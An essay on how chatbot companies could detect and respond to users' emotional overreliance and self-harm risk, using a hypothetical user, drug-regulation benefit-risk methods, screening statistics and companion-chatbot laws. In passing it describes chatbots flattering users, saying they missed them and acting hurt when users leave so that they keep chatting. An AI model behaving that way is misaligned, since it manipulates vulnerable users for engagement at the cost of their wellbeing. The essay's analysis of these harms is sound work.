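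In practice, repeated remarks will usually count for less than that. Someone who exaggerates will exaggerate every week, so her third dramatic remark adds little evidence to her first. A change in what someone says is often more informative. If Ruth used to mention plans with friends and now never does, her way of talking can't explain the difference, though a busy month might.

The company also has to decide how to combine repeated checks. If it tested everyone once a week at 99% specificity and acted on any positive result, about 41% of unaffected users would get at least one false flag within a year, assuming the errors are independent. Keeping a history of results reduces this problem only if the company requires a pattern before acting, such as flags in several separate weeks.

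Morrin and colleagues warn that a transcript can't reliably reveal someone's mental state, because two people can write similar things while one is agitated and the other calm. This limit applies even to a long history of chats. They suggest asking research participants after a chat how certain they feel and how strongly they want to continue, and finding out how they slept that night. A company could adapt those questions as a second test.

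OpenAI has started to use patterns across conversations for the most serious risks. Its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier conversations that may matter in a rare, high-risk situation. A model trained for safety reasoning writes the notes, and ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. For example, a user who asks for help writing a goodbye letter to his sister may just be moving abroad, but the request is alarming if he told ChatGPT last week that he wanted to die.

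In OpenAI's tests of deliberately difficult cases spread over several conversations, safe responses improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. These results are encouraging, but OpenAI doesn't give the rates before and after. If 39% is a relative improvement, it could mean a rise from 50% to about 70%, or from 70% to about 97%. The notes scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, which is fairly good, but a mistake in a note could affect several later conversations. In ordinary chats, users showed no meaningful preference between replies with and without the notes, so any harm to everyone else appears small.

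The summaries, as OpenAI described them in May 2026, would not help Ruth. They covered suicide, self-harm and harm to others, but not emotional reliance. OpenAI keeps them only for a limited time, whereas friendships can take months to lapse. They also help the model choose its next reply, which is different from deciding whether to respond to someone's overall pattern of use. A company could keep similar notes about reliance, but they would have to last much longer, and many people would find a permanent record of their loneliness more intrusive than a temporary note about a crisis.

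### Where the comparison with medicine breaks down

In a 1968 report for the World Health Organization, Wilson and Jungner set out ten criteria for screening programs, and health services still use them. The disease should be an important problem with a detectable early stage, and doctors should understand how it develops. There should be a suitable test that people find acceptable, an accepted treatment, facilities for diagnosis and treatment, and an agreed policy on whom to treat. The cost should be reasonable, and screening should be ongoing, not done just once.

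Monitoring chatbot users does well on the conditions of cost and continuity, since a classifier can run cheaply every day. Overreliance is also arguably a serious enough problem to meet the condition of importance. Most of the other conditions are hard for monitoring to meet.

No company can yet properly measure the percentages in the worked example, because there is no agreed diagnosis to check a classifier against. Even for depression, Negeri and colleagues found that the PHQ-9's sensitivity was typically about 21 percentage points higher when they judged it against interviews designed for clinicians than against fully scripted ones. Overreliance has no standard interview at all. If human reviewers provided the "true" labels and wrongly labeled 1% of unaffected users as overreliant, their 9,985 mistakes among a million users would far outnumber the 1,500 real cases. The company couldn't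 use those labels to tell a classifier with 99% specificity from one with 99.9%.

Consent is another difference. A patient who fills in the PHQ-9 knows that a doctor will read it. When the Ohio clinic asked 100 patients about its electronic screening, they mostly accepted it but had some concerns about confidentiality and follow-up. A chatbot user hasn't agreed to a psychological assessment in the same way, even if the terms of service allow one. $C$ should include the harm of screening people without their knowledge, which falls on everyone the company screens, including those it never flags. Such screening could also make the classifier worse, because users who discover it may stop confiding in the chatbot. The case for screening without specific consent is strongest when someone's life may be at risk, and much weaker when the aim is to find out whether Ruth is too attached to her chatbot.

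The company also has no proven treatment to offer. Doctors can treat depression, but Levis and colleagues note that trials have not established that screening for it benefits patients. Finding a case helps only if the person then gets effective care that she would otherwise have missed. There is even less evidence that screening for overreliance helps. The experiment in which people gave up AI for two weeks is encouraging, but it didn't test reminders. We don't know whether a reminder would help Ruth, so the $B$ in her company's calculation is largely a guess. A company could improve on that guess by randomly choosing which flagged users get a mild response, then asking all flagged users about their friends and sleep some months later.

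The last difference is that the chatbot may be causing the condition, so the share of affected users can change whenever the company changes the chatbot. If a more flattering update doubled that share from 0.15% to 0.3%, the positive predictive value at 99% specificity would rise from 11.9% to 21%, and a company relying on last year's figure would respond too rarely. The company also earns money from heavy users, so it may be tempted to overestimate how much an unneeded limit would annoy people, which would raise the threshold.

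But a company that contributes to a problem can often reduce it without identifying who has it. If the chatbot tells users that it missed them, the company can stop it from saying so to anyone. That change has no false positives in the usual sense, though it could disappoint people who enjoyed the affection. It would also reach the 150 affected users whom the classifier failed to flag, and Ruth would benefit whether or not her flag was right.

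## How should conflicting signals be combined?

Ruth's company now has a flag with an 11.9% chance of being right, a report that she sleeps better, and signs that she sees less of her friends. It could combine these into one weighted score, let a serious enough sign of harm override the rest, use each sign to update the probability that the chatbot is harming her, or set the good and bad signs side by side and let a person decide. An override works best for immediate danger, updating for patterns of use, and human judgment for releases. A weighted score is mainly useful for finding out how much a decision depends on the chosen weights.

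### A weighted score

A weighted score multiplies each sign by its importance and adds up the results:

$$S=\sum_i w_i x_i$$

Here $x_i$ is how well or badly the user is doing on sign $i$, and $w_i$ is the weight of that sign. Suppose the company rates each of Ruth's signs from −10 to +10. (The ratings and weights are invented.)

| Sign | Rating | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with answers | +8 | 1 | +8 |
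| Sleep | +6 | 2 | +12 |
| Time with friends | −7 | 2 | −14 |
| Distress at the thought of an evening without the chatbot | −4 | 1 | −4 |
| Total | | 6 | +2 |

The total is slightly positive, so the company would leave Ruth alone. But that outcome depends on her thumbs-up clicks, the least informative sign in the table. Without them, the total would be −6.

European drug regulators have tried a more careful version of this method, which compares options such as a drug and a placebo on every important effect. In *Benefit-risk methodology project* (2012), a team at the European Medicines Agency reports that groups of four to six assessors applied it to five drugs then under review, taking less than a working day for each. On average, the assessors rated it above their usual process on all 20 questions in a questionnaire. That shows they liked the method, but not that it improved their decisions.

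One of the team's charts would be useful to a chatbot company. It shows how the result changes as the weight on one effect goes from 0 to all 100 points, and it marks the effect in red if a shift of less than 5 points would change the result. Time with friends has 33 of the 100 points in Ruth's score. If the company raised that to 37 and kept the other weights in proportion to each other, her total would turn negative. The chart would therefore mark time with friends in red, and the company would learn that the score isn't enough to decide her case.

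A weighted score works best when a company is comparing several options whose effects are all moderate, such as three designs for a break reminder. It works less well for describing a person, because two users with the same total may need quite different responses. Nguyen and colleagues advise against combining the signs of overreliance into a single score, because dependence, deference to the chatbot and withdrawal from people involve different mechanisms.

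A more serious objection is that enough small pleasures can offset a death. Suppose a company gives one death the same weight as 10 million pleasant evenings. An update that gave each of 800 million users one more pleasant evening a week would then raise the score even if it also caused 79 deaths a week. Giving deaths more weight would lower the number that could be offset, but with any finite weight, small pleasures across a large enough audience could still offset a death.

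Defenders of scoring can reply that everyone accepts some risk of death for small pleasures. People drive to restaurants, and a city that refused to accept any risk to life for convenience would have to ban cars. This argument is reasonable for risks that nobody can easily avoid. But drivers take the risk partly for their own benefit, whereas the people who die because of an update may get nothing from it. The company also rarely has to choose between users' enjoyment and preventing deaths, because it can usually keep what people enjoy about an update and fix how the model answers suicidal users. A good total score makes that option easy to overlook.

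### A veto

Under a veto rule, the company chooses a few harm indicators in advance, sets a severity threshold for each, and responds whenever a user reaches one, regardless of any signs of benefit. A stated plan for suicide is the clearest case. The company can offer help without first checking other signals, such as how the user has been sleeping, so the rule can work within seconds.

The rule doesn't settle Ruth's case, because lapsed friendships and one dramatic remark wouldn't trigger any sensible veto. Most conflicts between signals are like hers. The company could add her remark to the list, but it would then have to respond to everyone who jokes about being unable to live without a chatbot.

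Long veto lists also multiply false alarms, so most indicators don't belong on them. In the illustrative chatbot with a million users, one veto with a specificity of 99% flags about 10,000 unaffected people. Ten such vetoes would flag about 95,000 if their errors were independent. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) proposes detecting risky behavior in the chatbot's replies instead of inferring harm to the user. It warns against treating individual detections as evidence of psychological harm and recommends using them to follow patterns over time.

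The company can remove some of the remaining false alarms by checking whether the harm is real. This doesn't weaken the veto rule, which only stops benefits from offsetting a harm. For example, if a user who describes a suicide plan turns out to be writing a novel, the novel is evidence that the user may have no plan, not a benefit to weigh against the plan.

A veto can also take away a real comfort. P11 told her chatbot that she had nothing left to live for, but she also said that talking to it brought her relief. If a veto had ended the conversation, she would have lost that relief perhaps when she most needed it. This is a good objection to vetoes that end conversations, but a veto only has to determine whether the company responds. The chatbot can respond by staying in the conversation, asking a direct question and helping her reach someone. False alarms would then mostly take up a few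 seconds of people's time, although a user who has to explain every week that she is fine may stop confiding in the chatbot.

### Updating the probability of harm

The updating rule multiplies the odds that a user is being harmed by how many times more common a new sign is among harmed users than among unharmed ones. The earlier calculation about the testers' doubts over HH works the same way.

If we count overreliance as harm, 1,350 of the 11,335 users like Ruth whom the classifier flagged were harmed and 9,985 were not, so her starting probability of harm is 11.9%. Suppose that 40% of harmed users and 50% of unharmed users report better sleep, and that mistakes in the sleep reports are independent of the classifier's mistakes. About 540 harmed and 4,993 unharmed users in the flagged group would then report better sleep. Ruth's better sleep is therefore slightly reassuring, because it lowers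 the probability that she was harmed to 9.8%.

Better sleep could just as well be a slightly worrying sign. If relief keeps people dependent, better sleep might be more common among harmed users. If 60% of harmed users and 50% of other users sleep better, the probability of harm rises to 14.0%.

The company doesn't need to know which result is right, because both are above the 4.8% threshold for sending a reminder and below the 33% threshold for alerting a relative. It should send Ruth the reminder and not call her mother.

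Her better sleep could hardly have changed either decision. If half of unharmed users sleep better, it would be a reason to cancel the reminder only if fewer than about 18% of harmed users also did. It would not justify the alert even if every harmed user slept better, because the probability of harm would still reach only 21%.

Asking Ruth about her friends could be far more useful. Suppose 70% of harmed users and 10% of unharmed ones would say they had turned down invitations in order to chat. If Ruth said yes, the probability of harm would rise from 11.9% to 49%, which is enough to justify the alert on these figures. If she said no, it would fall to 4.3%, and she wouldn't need even the reminder. The main strength of the updating rule is that a company can work out, before collecting more data, which answers might change what it does.

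The rule fails when signs overlap. Suppose the company also learns that Ruth is in a better mood, rates her chats highly, feels calmer and says the chatbot helps her. If each of these signs, like better sleep, appears in 40% of harmed and 50% of unharmed users, multiplying all five together lowers the probability to 4.2%, and the company cancels the reminder. But all five might come from the same nightly relief. In the extreme case where they always appear together, they give no more evidence than one sign, and the probability should stay at 9.8%.

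Nobody has properly measured these shares for chatbot users either. A company could try a range of plausible values, as in the sleep example, and pay for better measurements only when different values in that range would lead to different decisions.

Updating also treats Ruth's sleep only as evidence, but she presumably values it for its own sake, and that value belongs in the threshold. Suppose limiting her hours would do 10 points of good if she is overreliant and 5 points of harm if she isn't, which gives a threshold of 33%. If the limit would also worsen her sleep, a loss of 2 points in either case, it would do 8 points of good or 7 of harm, and the threshold would rise to 47%. The same good night's sleep can raise the estimated probability of harm and also make a strict response harder to justify. This isn't double counting, because sleep counts once as evidence of what is happening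 to Ruth and once as something she could lose.

### What doctors do about sleeping pills

Sleeping pills can produce the same combination of relief and dependence. Benzodiazepines such as temazepam help people fall asleep, but the body adapts to regular use. The pills then work less well, and a patient who stops suddenly may become anxious and sleep worse than before she started. In 1988, Britain's Committee on Safety of Medicines advised doctors to limit benzodiazepines to two to four weeks, and to use them for insomnia only when it was severe.

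The pill works on the first night, whereas dependence usually takes weeks to develop, so a short course provides much of the benefit with less of the risk. Doctors who follow this advice therefore don't have to decide whether better sleep outweighs the risk of dependence in general. A review date also prompts someone to reconsider the prescription even if the patient is happy with it. Without one, her satisfaction would be a reason to keep renewing it.

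Withdrawal can make a pill look more useful than it is. A patient who skips a dose and sleeps badly may conclude that she can't sleep without it, when the bad night is partly a result of having taken it for months. Ruth's company should be equally careful if she sleeps badly during an outage. The chatbot might help her sleep, or she might have become used to falling asleep after a chat. Her sleep after several weeks without it would be more informative.

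The comparison doesn't justify a four-week limit on chatbots. Doctors know much more about how people become dependent on benzodiazepines than on chatbots, and the evidence that chatbots bring quick relief and gradual isolation is weak. But a company can justify a review date without knowing exactly when dependence begins. It could ask every regular user of a companion app about sleep and friends after the first month and every few months after that, even if monitoring hasn't flagged a problem.

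Early checks are most useful when people can tell whether something works. *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023), a guide from the FDA, the US drug regulator, says that being able to tell this about a drug can help support approving it despite serious risks. Patients who see no benefit can then stop before they are exposed to more of the risk. Someone who tries a chatbot for her sleep could likewise stop after a few weeks if she still lies awake, but she might find it harder to notice how it is affecting her friendships.

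### Keeping benefit and harm separate

Under the last rule, the company records the benefits and harms separately, with the uncertainty about each, instead of calculating a total. A person then makes the decision and writes down the reasons. The FDA assesses new drugs this way, and acknowledges that the process "inevitably involves a qualitative, subjective judgment". The table adapts the four headings of the FDA's framework to Ruth's case.

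| FDA heading | Ruth's case | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis of condition | Lonely evenings and poor sleep | How bad they were before she had the chatbot |
| Current treatment options | Her friends; treatment for insomnia | Whether she would turn to them |
| Benefit | Better sleep; conversations she enjoys | Whether the chatbot caused the better sleep |
| Risk and risk management | Less contact with friends; one worrying remark; a reminder or a question could help | Whether her friends are simply busy |

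A sensible reviewer would probably ask Ruth about her friends and not try to change her hours. The updating rule led to the same question, but the reviewer can reach it without making up percentages.

The second row takes account of people's alternatives, which the other rules easily miss. The FDA may accept greater risks when patients have no good alternative, and it accepts less risk when safer treatments exist or the people taking a drug are healthy. A companion app might be worth some risk of dependence for a housebound man who has nobody to talk to, but not for someone whose friends keep inviting her out. Their ratings and hours of use would not show this difference in their circumstances.

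Human judgment is slow and inconsistent. At ten minutes per user, reviewing the 11,335 flagged users once would take about 1,900 hours. A service with 800 million users would need 800 times as much. Reviewers would also disagree, as OpenAI's clinicians often did when they judged the model's replies.

Human review is too slow to be the first response to most flags. Speed matters much less for the few cases that remain uncertain after an automatic follow-up question, and hardly at all for releases, which happen a few times a year and can wait several days.

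Inconsistency is harder to fix. Two people could judge each difficult case separately, and the company could occasionally slip in an old case to see whether its standards had drifted. A formula would be consistent, but someone still has to use their judgment to choose the weights. The formula then applies that judgment to everyone, even if it is bad, so the consistency is worth having only if the weights are roughly right.

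According to an EMA workshop report, drug regulators had no standard method either. The FDA's approach was mainly qualitative, while other methods assign weights. The two approaches can be used together. The EMA project team recommended a full weighted model mainly for difficult or contentious drugs, where the balance of benefits and risks could go either way, and thought a structured discussion might be enough for others.

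### A release decision needs more than averages

Human reviewers can still make a bad release decision if they see only averages. *Benefit-Risk Balance for Medicinal Products*, a 2025 report by an international group of drug regulators, companies and academics (CIOMS Working Group XII), shows why with an example of three invented treatments. The table uses its numbers but replaces the treatments with chatbot versions, success with better sleep, and side effects with lost friendships.

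| Out of 100 users | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep better | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Lose touch with friends | 30 | 50 | 50 |
| Sleep better and keep their friends | 35 | 0 | 50 |
| Sleep better but lose touch with friends | 15 | 50 | 0 |
| Lose touch with friends and sleep no better | 15 | 0 | 50 |
| Neither | 35 | 50 | 0 |

A company that saw only the top two rows would choose version A and consider B and C equally bad, even though B and C affect users very differently. With version B, everyone who sleeps better also loses touch with friends, so every user it helps is in Ruth's position. With version C, half the users sleep better and stay in touch with friends, while the other half lose touch with friends and sleep no better.

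If sleep and friendship matter equally, version B leaves nobody better off overall. Version C could be the best of the three if the company could tell in advance whom it would suit and offer it only to them. If the company couldn't tell, releasing C to everyone would leave half of them clearly worse off, which is arguably worse than releasing B. Neither the averages nor a weighted score based on them can distinguish these situations.

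To fill in the lower rows, a company has to measure sleep and friendships in the same people. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for language models optimized for people's wellbeing, recommends opt-in follow-ups days or weeks after a conversation. It suggests combining established questionnaires, such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale, with questions about the decision or behavior under study. For a release test, a company could ask everyone in both groups about their sleep and friendships a month later.

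The combined assessment should include people who have stopped using the chatbot. The CIOMS report makes the equivalent point about patients who switch drugs. Suppose eleven patients switch from treatment A to treatment C and then suffer a serious side effect of C, while nobody who started on treatment B has that problem. Treatment C may be the biological cause, but starting on A still led to the outcome. Similarly, if an update puts lonely users off and they move to a less careful companion app, what happens to them there is also a consequence of the update. A survey of the remaining users might even show an improvement, because the unhappiest people had left.

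The CIOMS group also recommends ranking each patient's whole outcome from best to worst, a method called Desirability of Outcome Ranking. A company could put "sleeps better and keeps her friends" at the top and death at the bottom, then compare every user of the new version with every user of the old one. If the new version's user does better in clearly more than half of the pairs, counting each tie as half a win, that is evidence for the release.

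This improves on separate averages because it compares people's overall outcomes, but it can't distinguish versions B and C either. Half of C's users do better than everyone in B and half do worse, so the result is exactly 50%. One extra death in 100,000 users would also barely change the result. The people deciding on a release therefore need to see the full table, with deaths and other disasters on a separate line.

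A chatbot release can be wrong for the public even if it would benefit some individuals. The FDA may refuse a drug that some patients would willingly take if the drug would do more harm than good across the intended population and nobody can predict who will benefit. For some drugs, such as opioids, the agency also counts harm to people who were never supposed to take them. Similarly, the company behind a companion app for adults should count harm to teenagers who get past its age check.

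### When to stop a test early

A company testing a new version must also decide what to do if worrying results appear halfway through. In large drug trials, this question often goes to a data monitoring committee, a group of independent experts who can see each treatment group's results while the trial continues. In 2024 draft guidance on these committees, the FDA says it is usually appropriate to require less proof to stop a trial for harm than to stop it for benefit.

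There is a good reason for this asymmetry. Participants who stay in a harmful trial may suffer damage that nobody can undo, whereas stopping it usually leaves them with the care they would have had anyway. A chatbot company is in a similar position when it tests an update, because it can put people back on the old version. It might decide to halt the test once it is 90% sure that a serious harm has increased, but launch the update early only if it is 99% sure of the benefit. (Both figures are invented.)

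The asymmetry is weaker for people who already rely on a product. If the company took away the chatbot Ruth has used for months, she would not simply return to her old life, and she might lose sleep as well. So the trial rules support stopping an update on fairly weak evidence, but not cutting off existing users on the same evidence.

The FDA also describes an exception for when a treatment seems to be working. The committee may then want a more precise estimate of a possible harm before it stops the trial. Similarly, if a chatbot update clearly improved sleep but might slightly reduce socializing, it would make sense to collect more data before stopping it. A possible increase in suicide attempts would justify stopping much sooner.

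Checking more often raises the chance of a false alarm. If a company tested a harmless update for harm at five evenly spaced points, using the usual 5% significance level each time, it would have about a 14% chance of at least one false alarm. The stopping rule should therefore state how often the company will check and correct for the repeated checks.

A chatbot company could easily copy two other features of these committees. Members see evidence of benefit as well as harm, which they need to judge whether a risk is worth taking, and they have no significant financial ties to the company running the trial apart from payment for committee work. The people who approve a chatbot update often work for a company that wants more daily users, and may find it hard to see a rise in return visits as a bad sign. The committee can also recommend something milder than stopping the trial, such as excluding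 a group at higher risk, changing the dose or warning participants.

### Choosing the weights before seeing the results

Better data can show how many people an update helps and harms, but not how many nights of good sleep are worth one lost friendship. The same problem arises when outcomes are much easier to count. The CIOMS report describes a trial of 11,016 people who had just had a stroke or a brief warning stroke. Half took the drug ticagrelor with aspirin, and the rest took aspirin with a placebo. Over the next 30 days, the ticagrelor group had 59 fewer strokes or deaths but 21 more cases of severe bleeding.

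If all these events are equally bad, the group had 38 fewer of them overall because of ticagrelor. If a severe bleed is three times as bad as the average stroke or death, the 21 extra bleeds count as 63 events, and the drug did slightly more harm than good. Few doctors would weigh a bleed that heavily, but the trial can't prove them right.

Relative figures make such judgments harder because they don't show how common each outcome is. Ticagrelor reduced the rate of strokes and deaths by 17% and roughly quadrupled the rate of severe bleeding, but severe bleeding was rare, so the trade-off was better than those figures suggest. The results for GPT-5.6 Sol, which tripled self-harm failures in simulated conversations and made about 60% fewer factual errors, are hard to weigh for the same reason. Before choosing weights, OpenAI would need to estimate how many real people each change affected and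 how seriously.

A company should write down its weights before it sees the results. Otherwise, a manager who wants to launch can find weights that favor launching, perhaps without realizing it. In Ruth's score, moving four points of weight toward friendship was enough to reverse the conclusion, and both versions would look reasonable. The FDA recommends specifying such analyses in advance, partly to reduce confirmation bias. OpenAI had to decide how much its testers' doubts about HH should count when it already knew that users liked the model.

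The company's staff shouldn't be the only people who choose. In a study that the CIOMS group describes, researchers wrote 20 profiles of patients with a bloodstream infection and asked 43 clinicians to rank them from the best overall experience to the worst. They ranked patients lower when problems accumulated, a pattern that separate totals for each problem would have hidden. A chatbot company could write 20 profiles of users, including one like Ruth, and ask users, their relatives and clinicians to rank them. The groups might well disagree, since heavy users may value the comfort more than clinicians do and relatives may care most about the missed dinners. The company would still have to make the final choice, but it would know which groups' priorities it was overruling.

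Fixed weights can be a problem when a test reveals a harm nobody expected. The company shouldn't ignore that harm just because it wasn't on the list, and can add it, record why, and publish the result with and without the change. Setting weights early also doesn't make them fair, since a company could decide in advance that return visits count for more than friendships. But if it publishes that choice, other people can at least object before the update reaches them.

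## What should follow when a user is both helped and dependent?

Suppose the company that runs Ruth's chatbot accepts that it probably helps her sleep and that she may have become dependent on it. The company should stop the chatbot from encouraging her to keep chatting, ask her about her friends, and leave her access alone unless her answers are worrying. It could do more, up to alerting a relative, but companies have published almost no evidence that any response leaves users better off.

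### Changing replies and suggesting a break

The mildest response is to change what the chatbot writes. When OpenAI updated GPT-5 in October 2025, it trained the model to encourage contact with other people if a user seemed too attached to it. OpenAI estimates that, in ordinary use, this led to about 80% fewer replies that fell short of its guidelines on emotional reliance. Clinicians who judged replies in difficult conversations found 42% fewer undesirable ones than with GPT-4o. These are large improvements in the replies, but OpenAI published no figures on whether users saw more of their friends.

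Nguyen and colleagues suggest matching the chatbot's reply to the problem. If a user keeps asking what to do about her boyfriend, the chatbot could ask what she thinks before giving advice, or offer several options. If the chatbot keeps upsetting her, it could remind her that its memory and personality may change. Nguyen and colleagues didn't test these ideas, but wrongly treating a user as dependent would do little harm, since she would only have to answer a slightly tiresome question.

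Break reminders, which ChatGPT already shows in long sessions, are almost as mild. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires companion chatbots to show one at least every three hours to users the company knows are minors. Chinese rules require a usage-time reminder after every two hours of continuous use, for adults too, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026).

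These reminders can miss even heavy users. If Ruth chats for an hour every night, she spends 365 hours a year with the chatbot without triggering one. Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*, adds that the California law is unclear about how long a pause must last to restart the clock. OpenAI's announcements give no figures on what people do after a reminder appears, so the main argument for reminders is that they impose little burden.

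### Asking the user

Ruth's log looks the same whether her friends have stopped going out or she is turning down their invitations so that she can chat. The company could tell the two apart by asking whether she has turned any down in the past month. It could also ask whether she has been late for work or missed anything she had promised to do, and what she thinks has improved her sleep. (It may be a new mattress.)

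OpenAI and Anthropic used their published surveys for research, not to decide how to treat individual users, so there is little evidence on whether asking a flagged user helps her. The reason to ask is that her answer could change what the company does next.

Dependence can bias Ruth's answer, though. She may worry that the company will limit her hours if she admits to a problem. She may also be ashamed, or feel so much better after each chat that the missed dinners don't seem important.

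The earlier calculation about turned-down invitations assumed that everyone answers honestly. Suppose instead that half of the harmed users who turned down invitations deny it. A "no" from Ruth is then weak evidence that lowers her probability of harm only to 8.9%, rather than 4.3%, so the company should send the reminder anyway. A "yes" is still strong evidence, though it raises the probability to 32% rather than 49%.

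P1, whose chats Nguyen and colleagues studied, told her AI companion that it had saved her and helped keep her alive. It had also encouraged her to see a doctor if her health got worse. But she felt guilty about not making more time for it, and she was hurt that it no longer sent her flowers and poems. If a company had asked P1 whether the companion was good for her, she would probably have said yes, and she might have been right. But her answer wouldn't have shown whether her guilt was keeping her from other people.

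A company can reduce the bias by asking about things people can count, such as how many times they saw a friend last week. The company should ask this itself rather than through the companion, because someone like P1 might not want to hurt the companion's feelings. Asking all regular users on the same schedule would make the question feel less like an accusation and would give the company an answer from Ruth's first month, before she had much reason to protect her evenings. If she saw friends six times a month then and only once now, the company doesn't have to rely on her opinion of the chatbot.

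### From suggestions to alerts

If Ruth's answers are worrying, the chatbot can suggest that she turn to other people. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) says that ChatGPT directs suicidal users to the 988 crisis line in the US and to Samaritans in the UK. Ruth doesn't need a crisis line, so a better suggestion would be to ring the friend she mentioned in March.

The evidence for such suggestions is mostly anecdotal. One participant, P11, took her chatbot's advice to confide in others and said it had helped. But another, P12, said she was sad to be venting to an AI because it felt as though she had nobody else. Telling her to call a friend could make her feel worse, so the chatbot might do better to help her find a club or a support group.

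Limiting features is a much bigger step. Character.AI has barred under-18s from open-ended chat, and California will soon require time limits for minors. The best evidence for limits is the experiment in which people gave up AI for two weeks, but it is weak evidence about someone who considers a chatbot her partner. The distress that followed when Replika suddenly removed erotic roleplay is a reason to be careful with such users. A limit that Ruth sets for herself would be safer than one the company imposes, since she could plan it around the evenings that matter to her.

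In human review, a stranger reads the user's chats. According to OpenAI, a small team reviews conversations in which users seem to be planning to harm others. The team can ban accounts, and the company may tell the police about an imminent threat of serious physical harm. As of August 2025, OpenAI did not refer self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy. OpenAI gave no figures on how often its reviewers judge these conversations correctly.

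The most intrusive response on this list is to alert someone who knows the user. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, and parents who link their account to a teenager's can be notified when the teenager shows signs of acute distress. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) describes "encouraging engagement from families" but doesn't give the number of families or alerts.

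Adults got a voluntary version in May 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that a user names one adult, who has a week to accept the role. If the monitoring software detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT first tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Trained reviewers then aim to assess the case within an hour. If they agree that it may be serious, the contact receives a short message that says self-harm came up and encourages them to check in, without giving any details of the chat.

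This design avoids some of the worst mistakes. P11 could have named a friend instead of someone in her household, and a false alarm would reveal less than a transcript would. But a user who has lost touch with everyone may have nobody to name, so the feature may miss some of the people who need it most. Users can also remove their contact at any time, including during a crisis. OpenAI hasn't reported how many people have signed up, how many alerts were warranted, or whether the contacts helped. The feature also covers only self-harm, so it wouldn't address Ruth's dependence even if it worked well.

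### Whose choice is it?

Ruth is an adult, and adults spend their evenings on plenty of things their friends consider a waste of time. If she would rather talk to a chatbot than go to another dinner party, that is her decision. She could also object that she never agreed to let anyone search her chats for signs of distress.

Nguyen and colleagues favor monitoring but take this objection seriously. They warn that monitoring could turn into surveillance, particularly if a company keeps the signals as a lasting profile or uses them to increase engagement. A record showing that Ruth is loneliest on Thursdays would help a company support her, but also help it choose when to sell her a subscription.

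The opposing argument is that Ruth's return can't count as consent to the chatbot's design, because the company earns money when she comes back and designed the chatbot she finds hard to leave. Similarly, a smoker who buys another pack of cigarettes isn't necessarily glad to smoke. OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that its goal isn't to hold people's attention, but two months later the head of ChatGPT was circulating a target for more daily users.

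This argument is convincing about what continued use shows, but it doesn't follow that the company should decide for Ruth. It would be odd if a company's conflict of interest gave it more power over the people it profits from. The conflict is a much better reason for the company to stop pressuring her to stay. It can keep the chatbot from acting hurt when she leaves and make the app easy to quit.

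The company could then ask Ruth, at a time when she isn't in the middle of a conversation, such as a Sunday morning, whether she wants a limit on weeknights or would like to try a week without the chatbot. If she takes the week off, sees her friends and still wants her evening chats back, that is far better evidence of consent than a year of logins. If she sets a limit and keeps overriding it at ten o'clock, she may then decide she wants one that takes a day to cancel.

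Companies can also be too restrictive. A company that fears lawsuits may find it safest to cut off anyone who seems attached, including people like P1, who credit a companion with keeping them alive. Companies would need much better evidence of harm than they now have to justify imposing a limit on an adult who has thought about it and doesn't want it.

### Minors and people in crisis

The argument from free choice is weaker for a 14-year-old. Parents already limit much of what children do, and a teenager has little experience of how hard it is to rebuild a friendship. So a company can reasonably turn on reminders and time limits for minors by default, on evidence that wouldn't justify imposing them on Ruth.

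But some alerts to parents are a bad idea, even with a lower threshold for limits. A boy may have told the chatbot that he is gay, or that his father hits him, and a careless message home could put him in danger. In August 2025, OpenAI was exploring whether teenagers could name another emergency contact, with parental oversight. That might help if a parent is part of the problem, though such a parent might also veto the choice.

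All of this depends on knowing which users are minors. SB 243's reminders are for users the company knows are minors, which gives the company little incentive to find out users' ages. Oregon's new law also covers users the company "has reason to believe" are minors, and Gluck thinks this probably requires companies to act when a user's behavior suggests they are a minor.

In a crisis, even an adult's wish to be left alone should carry less weight. Someone who plans to kill himself tonight may feel differently next week, and he can't reverse the decision if he dies. His wish for privacy shouldn't stop the company from responding. The crisis would justify contacting the person he chose for this purpose, but not tracking his friendships for the next six months.

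### What the law requires

As of late 2026, US laws on companion chatbots deal mainly with suicide and self-harm. Some newer laws also restrict designs that make users dependent, at least for minors. None of the rules in the table appears to require companies to measure how many of their users are dependent.

| Rule | Start | Suicide and self-harm | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's companion law | November 5, 2025 | Detect it and refer users to crisis services | No duty |
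| California's SB 243 | January 1, 2026 | Follow a published protocol, refer users to crisis services, report yearly from July 2027 | Break reminders for known minors |
| China's interim measures | July 15, 2026 | Step in and contact a guardian or emergency contact | Don't induce it; warn users who show signs of it |
| California's SB 1119 | Signed September 10, 2026 | Alert parents to threats of self-harm | Time limits for minors |
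| Oregon's SB 1546 | January 1, 2027 | Refer users to crisis services, do more if they stay at risk, report yearly | Break reminders for minors |
| Washington's HB 2225 | January 1, 2027 | Detect it, including eating disorders, and refer users to crisis services | Prevent designs that promote it in minors |

New York's law is the simplest. The New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) makes it illegal to offer an AI companion without a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring the user to help. The company must also tell users that they aren't talking to a human. The maximum penalty is $15,000 a day, according to Mitrani's *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*.

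California's SB 243 covers any chatbot that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, with exceptions such as customer service bots. Gluck thinks this definition could include general assistants. From July 2027, companies must tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous year and describe their suicide protocols. They must use "evidence-based methods" to measure suicidal thoughts. Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

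The number of referrals will be hard to interpret. It could rise because more users are suicidal, detection has improved or the app has grown. OpenAI says ChatGPT directed Adam Raine to seek help more than 100 times, so one teenager could add more than 100 to such a total. The law also bars companies from including anything else in the report, so a company that had measured dependence would have to publish the results elsewhere.

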